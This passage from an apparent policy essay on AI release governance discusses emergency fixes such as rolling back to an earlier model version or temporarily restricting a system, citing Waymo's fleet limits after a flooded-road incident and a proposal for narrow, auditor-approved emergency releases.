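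Developers can also reduce the tradeoff between speed and safety. OpenAI's quickest full remedy was to return to a version that hundreds of millions of people had already used, which needs far less testing than a new one. Where no good earlier version exists, temporarily restricting the system may be enough. After an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road in April 2026, the company put extra limits on how all 3,791 of its vehicles operated while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) notes that Waymo could do this immediately because it owned the whole fleet.

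A few emergencies will still require a new version. annawang would let the auditor release one named version early, solely to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a corrected one could counter. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the exception. The wording needs to be narrow because a developer in a hurry could describe almost any update as a fix.
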